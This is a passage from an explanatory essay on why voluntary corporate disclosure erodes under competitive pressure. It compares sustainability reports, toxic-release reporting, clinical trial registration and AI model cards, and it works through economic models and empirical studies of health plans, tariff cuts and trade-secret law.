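# Why voluntary disclosure regimes erode under competitive pressure

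## Four disclosure regimes and what erosion means

Under a voluntary disclosure regime, companies publish information about themselves that no law requires, such as yearly accounts of their carbon emissions or the results of safety tests on a new AI model. Some of these regimes grow and others shrink. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of medical studies in the US government's public registry rose by 73% over that period. Leading medical journals began requiring registration for publication that September. Two decades later, disclosure by AI developers declined. Their average score on a yearly transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

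The fall in the index probably overstates the change. The researchers rewrote their test between the two editions, so 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 stayed the same. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges that they also added four companies, all of which ranked in the bottom half. Even so, some companies withheld facts they had published a year earlier.

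One explanation for such declines is rivalry between firms. A fact that reassures customers may also help a competitor, and a company that admits a weakness can lose sales to one that keeps quiet. If so, competition should reduce disclosure unless something else sustains it. Four regimes can help test this because the consequences of staying silent differed widely among them. Companies could stop issuing sustainability reports. US factories had a legal duty to report their toxic releases on a fixed form, while researchers who didn't register a clinical trial could not publish it in the leading journals. The main pressure on AI developers has been public ranking.

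### The four regimes

A sustainability report is a company's yearly account of its environmental, social and governance performance, goals and risks. Investors, regulators, business customers and campaign groups read it. The consultancy G&A found that 20% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 published one in 2011 and 99% did in 2024. The report is still voluntary for most US companies, and a company that skips a year pays no fine. At worst, it can expect awkward questions from investors who still care about the report. The European Union and California have passed laws that require some companies to do part of this reporting.

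The Toxics Release Inventory was compulsory from the start. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), larger facilities in certain industries, such as manufacturing, metal mining and power generation, must file a form for each listed chemical they use above a set amount. The list now has 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories. Facilities report how much of the chemical they released into air, water and land, and how much they recycled, burned for energy or treated. They send the forms to the EPA and to their state or tribe by July 1 each year, and the EPA puts the data online. Facilities that don't file risk fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation, according to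 EPA's *Compliance and enforcement* (1988). In September 2025 the agency announced settlements with four companies in New York, New Jersey and Puerto Rico that had failed to report (EPA, 2025).

The inventory is the contrast case among the four because the law requires companies to disclose. Its voluntary counterpart is the 33/50 Program, in which companies pledged to cut their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals. It aimed for a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. The agency first invited 555 companies in February 1991, and by March 1994 it had invited more than 8,000, of which nearly 1,200 joined (Arora and Cason 1994, *Resources*). No one could enforce a pledge or penalize a company for breaking one. The programme is an imperfect match for the other voluntary regimes because companies promised to pollute less, not to disclose more. The data that showed whether they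 kept their pledges came from the compulsory inventory.

Clinical trials have a mixed regime. A drug company, university or public agency that runs a trial enters its design in a public registry, including the treatment under study and the outcome that will count as success. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 under a US law that covered only some trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors went much further. From September 2005, its twelve member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it. New trials had to be registered before the first patient enrolled, which is called prospective registration. The journals acted as a gatekeeper, a body that controls something firms need and grants it only to those who disclose. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007), editors of these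 journals, recall in *Clinical trial registration* that sponsors feared the rule would "stifle competition". Many other journals still adopted it.

The documents that AI developers publish began as a proposal from researchers, most of them at Google. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, argued that every released model should come with a model card, a document of one or two pages that describes its intended uses, performance and limits. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. A card has nine sections:

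- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as the groups of people or conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" expresses the hope that buyers will use the cards to compare models, giving developers a reason to write them. But it doesn't require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it concedes that details of the training data may be impossible to provide. So from the beginning, a developer could follow the format and still leave out what its rivals would most like to know.

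A system card is a longer document that a developer issues with an AI release to report capability tests, risk tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). Most big releases now come with some mix of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports, but developers choose different tests and may run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes how hard this makes comparison. The regime lacks the standardized format of the toxic-release forms, whose fixed fields and units make gaps visible. A developer that published nothing has so far risked mainly bad publicity and a low place in the transparency index, which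 first appeared in October 2023. California and the European Union have since passed laws that require some disclosure about the risks of the most capable models.

### Exit, delay, thinning and selection

Erosion is a fall in disclosure over time. A company that has never published anything is opaque, but its disclosure hasn't eroded. Measuring erosion therefore requires assessing disclosure by the same standard on at least two dates. Erosion takes four forms.

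Exit, the simplest form of erosion, occurs when firms stop reporting. Researchers measure it by counting the firms that report, preferably within a fixed group. Seven AI developers wrote a report for the transparency index in 2025, down from fourteen the year before, even though the index's researchers had approached 23 companies, up from 19. Leaving the index is only a partial exit, since a developer may still publish elsewhere. Meta came closer to full exit when it released its flagship model, Llama 4, without a technical report.

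Delay is the number of days between an event and the report on it, such as between a model's release and the publication of its model card, or between the enrolment of a trial's first patient and the trial's registration. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model, and British lawmakers asked how this fitted with the company's public commitments. Even a complete card is less useful when it is late, because people are already using the model.

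A count taken partway through a year cannot distinguish late reports from abandoned ones. The Conference Board's *Why Fewer Companies Are Publishing Sustainability Reports in 2025* counted 432 reports from companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US firms, in the first half of 2025, down from 831 in the first half of 2024. The business news site Trellis reported that the researcher behind the count expected companies to file later in the year rather than not at all. This was partly right. Close to 300 companies that had reported in 2024 published nothing in 2025, according to Trellis, so the midyear gap of 399 reports had narrowed by the end of the year but not closed.

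Thinning means that reports still appear but contain fewer facts. If a form has fixed fields, anyone can count how many the reporter filled in. Zarin and colleagues did this for the field for a trial's primary outcome and found it blank in 24% of the 2,670 records that companies added to the registry in the summer of 2005. A filled field can also contain almost no information. Some companies had entered phrases like "investigational drug" as the name of the treatment, so anyone checking the records carefully also has to grade the answers.

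Overall scores can also hide reductions in disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Its total score in 2025 was still 66, compared with 25 in 2023.

Selection, where only favourable facts appear, is the hardest form to detect because a report does not show what it omits. Readers need independent data to check it. They can compare a published trial with its registry entry to see whether the researchers switched to an outcome that made the drug look better. They can also compare a company's claims about its pollution with the toxic-release data, although the company supplies those figures too, under threat of a fine. Outsiders have less to check a system card against. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped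 with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or a model that had already seen the answers.

### Whether disclosure lasts and whether it works

People often confuse whether disclosure lasts with whether it makes companies behave better. The Environmental Protection Agency presents its inventory as a strong incentive for companies to improve their environmental performance, and supporters of the 33/50 Program could point to a fall of more than 40% in releases of the target chemicals between 1988 and 1992, ahead of the goal. This fall in pollution does not show whether the companies would have kept publishing their figures if the law had let them stop.

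Whether a disclosure regime lasts is a separate question from whether it changes conduct. A mandate can produce reports for decades that nobody acts on, and a voluntary scheme can change conduct for a few years before it lapses. The argument that competition erodes disclosure is only about whether disclosure lasts. Conduct matters to that argument only because a company with improving figures has more reason to keep publishing them.

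### Explanations other than competition

Disclosure can decline in a competitive industry for reasons other than competition. Political change, fear of lawsuits, the cost of reporting and a loss of interest among readers can each cause a decline, and several of these were at work together in 2025.

Political change is the most visible. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes sustainability reporting standards, described 2025 as a year of political pushback in the United States and regulatory retreat and revision in Europe. The Conference Board's *DEI in Transition* found that the share of large US companies publishing key workforce diversity figures also fell that year. A competitor gains little from knowing how many of a firm's managers are women, so the political fight over diversity programmes explains this decline better than rivalry does. New laws can also reduce voluntary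 disclosure before they take effect. The law firm Fenwick's *Sustainability Reporting is Down in 2025* (2025) relays The Conference Board's view that many companies were holding back voluntary reports while they worked out how to comply with new mandates.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to remove particular claims. An environmental promise in a report can become evidence in a greenwashing case, in which a company is accused of making its business look greener than it is. G&A's *A Reporting Paradox* lists this risk among the likely causes of the 2025 decline.

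Reporting also takes money and staff time, apart from what a firm loses when rivals use its information. In the early 1990s estimates of the cost of toxic-release reporting ranged from the agency's $4,000 per chemical to the chemical industry's $7,000. One AI developer declined to take part in the 2025 index because its team was too busy. If this burden drives a decline, small firms should give up first, and the drop in sustainability reports was concentrated among small and mid-sized companies. Half-year counts fit this pattern. Orrick's *How Major Corporations Are Changing Their Sustainability Reporting Practices* (2025) reports a 26% fall among the large firms of the S&P 500, compared with 48% in The Conference Board's broader group. But small firms may also face less pressure from investors, so their size alone does not prove that the burden of reporting was the reason.

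A company also has little reason to keep writing for readers who have lost interest, and most accounts of the 2025 decline mention reduced pressure from investors. For AI, the problem may be that developers never settled who their readers were. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom companies should publish for and which decisions the reports might inform. At least one group of readers, the people who download models, does seem to respond to disclosure. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reported that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models.

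The best way to separate these causes is to look at which firms stop disclosing and what they withhold. This can be hard with training data, because both rivals and copyright holders would like to know what a developer used. Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, so a developer's silence could reflect either competition or fear of lawsuits, or both. Withholding a figure for computing power points more towards competition, because the figure is of little use to a copyright plaintiff, though withholding it also spares the developer questions about energy use.

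Wan and colleagues doubt that any industry-wide pressure explains their results. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and they attribute this spread mainly to how much each company cares about transparency. But IBM sells mostly to other businesses, and such companies scored well as a group, so differences in customers and rivals may explain the spread as much as differences in priorities do.

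## Why firms disclose unasked, and how rivalry weakens the reasons

Customers who suspect that a silent firm is hiding something can push it to publish facts that no law requires. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under strict assumptions, this suspicion leads every firm but the worst to disclose, a result economists call unraveling. Rivalry strengthens a good firm's reason to disclose, because the firm wants customers to tell it apart from bad ones, but rivalry also undermines the assumptions behind this result.

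### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or something vague, but may not lie. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six apples." A seller with seven could have charged more by promising at least seven, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they assume that a box with no label is empty. Buyers pay only for the smallest number that fits the label, so the seller does best to print the true number.

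When there are many firms, disclosure spreads downward from the best. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 gain by revealing too. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

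Buyers can reason this way without any experience with a seller, just by asking who would profit from silence. Grossman found that the argument works even for a monopolist. He considered the competitive case fairly obvious, because a good seller whom buyers confuse with bad ones can disclose and charge more.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but cannot misreport them. A buyer who can tell that something is missing responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. The argument weakens when buyers cannot tell that something is missing, as when a system card leaves out a test.

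If unraveling worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough, and a mandate to disclose would add nothing. It requires four conditions:

- Disclosure costs the firm nothing.
- Whatever the firm discloses is true, and readers can check it cheaply. They can weigh a diamond, but Grossman notes that they cannot easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best in the world.
- Everyone knows that the firm holds the information.
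- The firm cares how investors or buyers value it.

Suijs (2001), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, adds that a firm may not know how its audience will react. In this model a firm knows its own return but not whether a rival's is higher, and an investor who sees both can pick the better one. Firms may then withhold relatively high returns, because the investor will put money into the industry anyway, and disclose relatively low ones, because the investor would otherwise go elsewhere.

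### What a cost of disclosure does

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. The cost could be an auditor's fee, but in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), a survey of the field, he considers the most compelling case to be proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses when rivals use the information it discloses.

A small example shows how the cost works. Each firm has a quality x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and which only the firm knows. Investors value a firm at the quality they expect it to have. Disclosure costs c, so a firm that discloses is worth x − c. Investors cannot tell silent firms apart, so they value each one at the average quality of the silent group. If every firm below some level t stays silent, that average is t/2. A firm exactly at t does equally well either way:

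t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

This t is the disclosure threshold, the quality level below which a firm does better by staying silent.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Threshold (t) | Firms that disclose | Value of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All but the worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0.5 |

When the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of firms that disclose falls by half, but the cost alone explains only part of the drop. If investors still valued silent firms at 0.1, every firm above 0.4 would gain by disclosing, so 60% would disclose. But the silent group now includes better firms, and its average rises to 0.2. Once investors value silent firms at that average, firms between 0.4 and 0.5 stop disclosing too, which raises the average again. This unraveling in reverse continues until only firms above 0.6 disclose.

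Rising proprietary cost thus erodes disclosure even though no firm lies and investors judge the silent group correctly. Firms with quality between 0.2 and 0.6 stop disclosing, while the best continue to publish. At a cost of 0.3, a firm of quality 0.55 stays silent although it is better than average, so its silence is weak evidence that it has something bad to hide.

Smith points out that firms in this model would be better off if they could all commit never to disclose. Disclosure raises the value of some firms and lowers that of others, but the average stays the same, so the costs are a pure loss to the group. When disclosure costs 0.1, firms lose 0.08 each on average. Society may still gain, because rivals and other readers can use the information.

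### Doubt about what a firm knows

Silence is also safer if readers are unsure whether the firm has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, modeled this case. Disclosure is again free in their models, but each firm has information about its quality only with probability p, and a firm without information cannot prove that it has none.

The silent group now mixes two kinds of firms. A share 1 − p of all firms have no information, and their average quality is 0.5. A further share p × t have information but are below the threshold, and their average is t/2. A firm at the threshold is indifferent when its own quality equals the average of the whole silent group. Solving for t gives:

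t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If every firm has the information, p is 1, the threshold is 0 and unraveling is complete. The threshold is 0.24 at p = 0.9 and 0.41 at p = 0.5. When p is 0.5, only about 29% of firms disclose. Half have nothing to report, and the remaining 21% withhold a poor result by passing as firms with nothing to report.

In this model the threshold stays below the average quality of 0.5, so doubt protects only firms with below-average results. A high proprietary cost can keep good firms silent too. Researchers who later learn how good the silent firms were could use this difference to tell the two causes apart.

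When some firms never run a test, silence is safer for firms that ran it and disliked the results. Firms also have a reason not to test. Verrecchia's survey describes models in which a manager does best by committing never to learn the information, because learning it would tempt the manager to disclose it at a cost.

Readers can plausibly doubt that a firm has some kinds of information, but not others. Smith thinks such doubt fits drug development, where outsiders cannot predict when results will arrive, but asks how a firm could know nothing about its own earnings. Similarly, readers may not know whether an AI developer tested its model for a particular danger, but the developer surely has some idea how much computing power it used for training. Doubt cannot explain its silence about that figure, though proprietary cost might.

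### The kind of rivalry matters

A fixed cost c is a convenient simplification. Smith warns that it suits an audit fee better than competitive harm, which depends on how rivals use the information. Some disclosures lead a rival to retreat, so the firm gains from publishing them.

*Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) compares four cases in a market with two firms. Each firm may learn something about either demand or its own production costs, and the firms compete by choosing either how much to produce (Cournot competition) or what price to charge (Bertrand competition). For each case, the table shows what happens when a firm publishes good news and which disclosure policy it would choose before knowing the news.

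| Good news about | Firms choose quantities | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for the product | Rival produces more, which hurts the firm. Policy: withhold | Rival raises its price, which helps the firm. Policy: disclose |
| The firm's own costs | Rival produces less, which helps the firm. Policy: disclose | Rival cuts its price, which hurts the firm. Policy: withhold |

When a firm that has not committed to a policy in advance stays silent, its rival wonders why, and this suspicion drives unraveling. Darrough found that firms choosing quantities would then reveal almost all their news about demand, even though they would have preferred a policy of silence. Firms that set prices and sell very similar products would still seldom reveal their costs. Smith corrects the two cases in which Darrough finds full disclosure, a result that seems to hold only when the rival is certain that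 the firm has information. Otherwise, a firm can again hide bad news by staying silent, because the rival cannot tell whether it has anything to disclose.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that firms disclose selectively. *Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition*, a working paper, describes an experiment on a market where two firms choose how much to produce, in which managers received private information about industry-wide costs. The managers disclosed unfavourable news and withheld favourable news, and their competitors adjusted production accordingly.

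The threat of a new competitor can increase disclosure. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) considers an established firm that faces one potential entrant. Good news would please the firm's investors but might attract the entrant, and the reverse is true of bad news. As Smith explains, the firm discloses everything if outsiders are already optimistic about the market or if entry is cheap. The entrant would probably come anyway, so a firm with good news loses little by telling investors, and a firm with bad news can use it to deter entry. If outsiders are pessimistic or entry is expensive, the firm may do better to withhold good news.

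Verrecchia objected that such models exaggerate how well bad news deters entrants. He notes in the 2001 survey that researchers who model entry have claimed that competition encourages disclosure, while those who model firms already in the market have claimed the opposite. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether more competition generally means less disclosure, so field tests have to address each kind of competition separately.

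Smith observes that news of major technical progress at one firm may lead its rivals to produce less, so the firm has reason to announce it. But sharing details that would help rivals develop the same technology hurts the firm. A firm under competitive pressure may therefore keep publishing its results while withholding its methods. If so, rivalry will often make reports less detailed, which counting the firms that still issue them won't reveal.

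### Disclosure as a shared good

Customers may trust an industry as a whole, particularly if they struggle to tell its products apart. One firm's disclosure then builds trust in its competitors too, and they can free-ride by disclosing nothing themselves.

Suppose an industry has five firms. Each disclosure is worth 1 to every firm, including the one that makes it, and costs that firm 3. If all five disclose, each receives 5 and pays 3, for a gain of 2. If one firm stops disclosing, it receives 4 from the others' disclosures and pays nothing, while the other four gain only 1 each.

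A firm that discloses gives up 3 and gets back 1 from its own disclosure, so it does better by 2 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. Every firm reasons the same way and none disclose, which leaves them all with 0. This happens even if the firms trust and understand each other. A joint promise does not help, because each firm still gains 2 by breaking it.

Under a rule that binds all five firms, each gains 2, compared with 0 without the rule, so even a firm that would never disclose alone should support it. A penalty of more than 2 for silence is enough to enforce the rule. Exemptions quickly reduce the benefit to the firms still covered. If the rule covers only four firms, each of them gains 1 while the exempt firm gains 4. If it covers only three, those three gain nothing.

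Darrough found a similar dilemma between two firms that choose quantities and have private information about demand. Each learns from the other's disclosure, and unless their products are very close substitutes, both earn more when both disclose, but each would still rather withhold its own information. Darrough doubts that a trade association could enforce an agreement to disclose, but a securities regulator could. Firms might therefore lobby for a rule that requires them to publish information they would not publish voluntarily.

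Firms will not always welcome such a rule. Darrough found that even a binding agreement to disclose lowers firms' profits when they compete by setting prices and the information concerns their costs. Industry opposition to a mandate may therefore reflect a real competitive loss. But it is weak evidence about whether the public would benefit, because the five-firm example and Darrough's profit comparison both leave out most of the people who read the reports.

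### Why past disclosure makes silence harder

A firm that published last year finds it harder to stay silent this year. Eti Einhorn and Amir Ziv extended the model of doubt to several periods in 2008. In their version, a firm that has information in one period is more likely to have it in the next, so readers who saw a report last year expect the firm to have something to report again.

Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a firm of quality 0.3 has information. Under the earlier formula, the threshold is 0.41, so the firm can stay silent. If its past reports raise that chance to 90%, the threshold falls to 0.24 and the firm does better to disclose. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* reports that the effect of managers' own past decisions accounts for 70.3% of the correlation over time in whether they issue forecasts.

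A firm that expects to be stuck with a disclosure practice is less willing to begin it, so stickiness may make voluntary disclosure slow to start as well as slow to end. Stickiness also gives disclosure less protection against a rise in proprietary cost. If readers already know that a firm has the information, another year of reports cannot make them surer, and the firm stops reporting once the cost exceeds the benefit.

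Managers also think about more than this year's share price. Smith notes that they often disclose bad news, more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue if they delay. Either motive can keep firms disclosing when the simple threshold model predicts they would stop.

### How a mandate can crowd out voluntary disclosure

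A legal duty to publish some facts can lead firms to volunteer fewer others. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, explain the usual reasoning. Mandatory disclosure narrows the range of what a silent firm might be hiding, so investors judge its silence less harshly and the firm has less reason to disclose more.

In the earlier example, disclosure costs 0.1 and 80% of firms disclose. A firm of quality 0.6 publishes its exact figure because investors would otherwise value it at 0.1. If a law then requires every firm to state, at no cost, whether its quality is above or below 0.5, investors know that this firm is in the upper half. Firms between 0.5 and 0.7 now withhold their exact figures and investors value them at 0.6, so this firm saves the cost of publishing. In the lower half, firms between 0 and 0.2 withhold their exact figures as before.

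The share of firms that voluntarily publish their exact quality falls from 80% to 60%. The law leaves readers less informed overall, because twice as many firms stay silent and the range of possible values for each silent firm is as wide as before. A much more detailed law would avoid this. If it placed every firm within a band of 0.02, voluntary disclosure would stop, but readers would already know nearly everything.

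Banerjee and colleagues find that a mandate can leave investors more uncertain when disclosure costs little and managers are very likely to have the information. They suggest that sustainability reporting meets these conditions, since most large companies already published reports without a mandate.

They also identify conditions in which a mandate increases voluntary disclosure. One is when disclosure is expensive and investors do good research of their own. A strong firm may then stay silent and rely on investors to discover its quality and bid up its shares. Once the mandate makes figures public, investors trade less on their own research, so the share price reflects the silent firm's quality less closely and the firm has more reason to publish. Another is when investors are unsure whether the manager has any information. They can then overvalue silent firms, and sufficiently precise public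 information reduces this advantage of silence. Field studies of how mandates affect voluntary disclosure have produced mixed results.

A mandate could require firms to run a test and confirm that they ran it, but leave them free to withhold the result. Readers would then know that every firm had a result. In the model of doubt, this raises p from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0, so firms disclose their results voluntarily. If publishing a result carried a proprietary cost of 0.1, however, firms with quality below 0.2 would still stay silent.

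## Whether more competition reduces disclosure when measured

In theory, competition can either increase or reduce disclosure, so researchers have looked for markets where competition varies by place or changes suddenly. The most direct comparison comes from US health plans in the 1990s, which chose whether to publish standard quality measures and faced different numbers of rivals in different counties.

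### Health plans and their local rivals

A health maintenance organization (HMO) is an insurer that mainly covers care from its own network of doctors. Patients struggle to judge how good that care is, and by the early 1990s HMOs had a poor reputation. In 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a non-profit, began inspecting plans that applied for accreditation. A plan paid $10,000 to apply and spent another $20,000 to $90,000 on preparation, and the committee published its decision even if it rejected the plan. From 1996, plans nationwide could also release a standard set of statistics, such as breast cancer screening rates, without paying a fee.

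Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, studied 901 HMOs across 3,020 counties between 1991 and 1998. Within a county over time, after adjusting for costs and demand, the share of plans applying for accreditation fell by 0.75 percentage points with each additional plan. A plan was about 10% less likely to make its first application at any given time for each extra competitor it faced.

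This effect is small next to the growth of accreditation. The average number of plans per county rose from 3.2 in 1991 to 5.5 in 1998, which by Jin's estimate would lower the share applying by less than 2 percentage points. Over the same years, the share of HMOs that had accreditation or were seeking it rose from 3% to 36%. Disclosure therefore spread as competition increased, though competition may have slowed it.

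Jin's explanation is that accreditation sets a plan apart from competitors that lack it, and that this advantage shrinks as more of them get it. The explanation does not depend on rivals exploiting the disclosed information. Plans with few competitors tended, weakly, to make the same choice about accreditation as those competitors, while plans with many tended to make the opposite choice. To rule out local conditions as the cause, Jin replaced the competitors' decisions with those of plans that had the same parent companies but operated elsewhere, and the pattern held. Once the estimates account for how plans respond to competitors' decisions, extra rivals make no clear difference to a plan's choice if none of them has applied for accreditation.

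Counties with more plans were also more likely to have at least one applicant and less likely to have every plan apply. Jin reads this as further evidence that plans were trying to set themselves apart, but the fall in the average share is better evidence, because chance could also produce this pattern. If each plan independently had a 30% chance of applying, at least one would apply in 51% of counties with two plans and 83% of counties with five. All would apply in 9% of counties with two plans and almost none with five.

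Jin stresses that even that fall is a correlation. Plans that intend to disclose may prefer to enter counties with few competitors, which would produce the same result even if competition did not discourage disclosure.

Of the 329 HMOs that released quality statistics in 1997, 161 stopped in 1998. Another 130 joined, and the total fell only to 292, so a simple count would have missed most of the exits. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reports that plans in the bottom third for quality in 1997 were three to four times more likely to stop than others. Among plans that published in 1998, those in the bottom third were almost six times more likely to stop the next year.

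These multiples compare odds, which exaggerates the difference when exits are common. If a third of the best plans had withdrawn in 1998, odds 3.6 times higher would mean that 64% of the worst did, about twice the share and still a large gap. The comparison did not account for how many rivals each plan had, which is a more important limit than the age of the data, the critics' objection. It is therefore strong evidence of selection but provides little evidence on whether competition caused it.

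### How people read silence

A low-scoring plan benefits from withdrawing only if its customers don't assume the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do assume the worst, using a laboratory game. One player had private information and could reveal it or stay silent, and a second player then responded. The first players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended heavily on how they expected the second player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many second players were not sceptical enough of silence, at least until they had received repeated feedback.

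Mild trust of this kind can keep many firms silent even when disclosure is free. In the earlier example, where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, suppose readers value silent firms halfway between the true average quality of silent firms and the average quality of all firms. A third of firms then do better by staying silent.

Unraveling requires feedback, so it probably works better with some audiences than others. Someone who picks a health plan once a year seldom learns the quality of the plans that didn't disclose it, whereas a professional investor sees many companies' results every few months. But the game is a poor guide to markets where competitors, journalists or regulators draw attention to a firm's failure to disclose.

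### Import competition

A cut in import tariffs exposes domestic companies to more competition for reasons that have little to do with any one company's disclosure policy. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares how disclosure changed in industries whose tariffs fell with how it changed in other industries over the same period.

*Product Market Competition and Managerial Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts* (Huang, Jennings and Yu, 2017) applied this method to large US tariff cuts. Managers of domestic companies issued significantly fewer forecasts of annual earnings after the cuts. The drop was larger where imports rose more and where forecasts were more likely to help rivals. The proprietary cost explanation predicts these results, which concern existing rivals rather than potential entrants.

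It is less clear how a rival would use an earnings forecast. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, question what competitive advantage a firm gives up by issuing one shortly before it announces its earnings. Managers may also have had a smaller audience for their forecasts. *Financial analyst coverage for U.S. firms facing foreign competition* reports that fewer analysts followed US manufacturers after large tariff cuts between 1984 and 2005. Cheap imports can also make earnings harder to predict, which would discourage forecasts even if no competitor read them.

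*Industry Peer Competition and Management Earnings Forecasts* reports that earlier research on forecasts had mixed results. It found that companies facing more competition from industry peers were less likely to forecast a single figure and more likely to give a range, which is a less precise disclosure.

Ryou, Tsang and Wang (2022), in *Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures*, used tariff cuts to study how competition affects social-responsibility reports. After the cuts, companies were less likely to publish a report, published less often and wrote shorter reports. Companies in more competitive markets were also less likely to pay an outsider to check the report or to follow the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, both of which make it harder to publish only favourable facts. The results held when the researchers measured competition in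 other ways, such as by how similar companies' products were or how much competition managers perceived.

*Does product market competition foster corporate social responsibility?* found that US companies expanded their social programmes after tariff cuts between 1992 and 2005, apparently to distinguish themselves from foreign rivals. If both findings are right, companies reported less even though they were doing more, so cuts to social programmes would not explain the decline in reporting.

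A shortage of money doesn't explain the cuts well either, because companies facing intense competition tended to spend more on advertising after they cut back their reports. Ryou and colleagues conclude that companies were hiding competitively sensitive activities from rivals, and that the advertising probably made up for the lost disclosure. The same pattern could also arise if companies decided that advertisements would reach more customers than long reports.

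### Trade secrets

The number of competitors is a poor measure of what a firm loses by disclosing. Li and colleagues point out that proprietary costs could be high or low in an industry with few firms, depending on whether the threat comes from existing rivals or new ones. Many earlier findings also relied on measures of concentration that left out private companies, and those findings no longer held when other researchers included these companies.

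Li and colleagues therefore used a change in the law: since the 1970s, courts in some US states have adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. It lets an employer stop a worker from joining another company on the grounds that the worker would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. As Zhang explained to Tan (2019), in *Deciding How Much To Disclose*, rivals that can no longer learn secrets by hiring staff depend more on what a firm publishes. Publishing then harms the firm more, although it has no more competitors than before.

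The study covered more than 28,000 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 1994 and 2010. After courts adopted the doctrine, companies revealed less about who their customers were. A competitor that learns a customer's name can approach that customer with a better offer. The effect was stronger in industries where new firms could easily threaten existing ones. The name of a good customer would attract such firms, unlike bad news about a market, which may deter them.

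The effect was also stronger among companies that depended less on outside finance. They had less to gain from satisfying investors, so the same competitive harm was more likely to outweigh the benefit of disclosure.

This design isolates proprietary cost better than the tariff studies do, but the legal change could have affected disclosure in another way. Trade-secret law generally protects only information that a company has tried to keep secret, so lawyers may have advised clients to withhold customer names to strengthen a future court case. US securities rules also require companies to name some major customers, so part of the fall may reflect weaker compliance with those rules rather than a change in voluntary disclosure.

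Some kinds of disclosure increased. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* examined the same doctrine and found that managers issued earnings forecasts more often and for periods further ahead. The increase was greater among companies with more competition and more intensive research and development. This contradicts the idea that competitive pressure reduces disclosure in general.

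The doctrine may have made some disclosures safer, which would reconcile the findings. If employees can't take the details of a new product to a rival, a forecast that hints at its success helps the rival less. Another possible explanation is that companies offered investors forecasts to make up for the facts they had begun to withhold.

Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that companies that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information and volunteered more of other kinds. The additional disclosure did not fully make up for the loss, and overall transparency fell. Glaeser used annual filings and later lawsuits to identify companies that relied on trade secrets, and also used differences in when states passed the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. A company that turns to secrecy may be changing its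 products or technology at the same time, but the differences in when states passed the law make it less likely that such changes explain the whole result.

### What compulsory reporting costs firms

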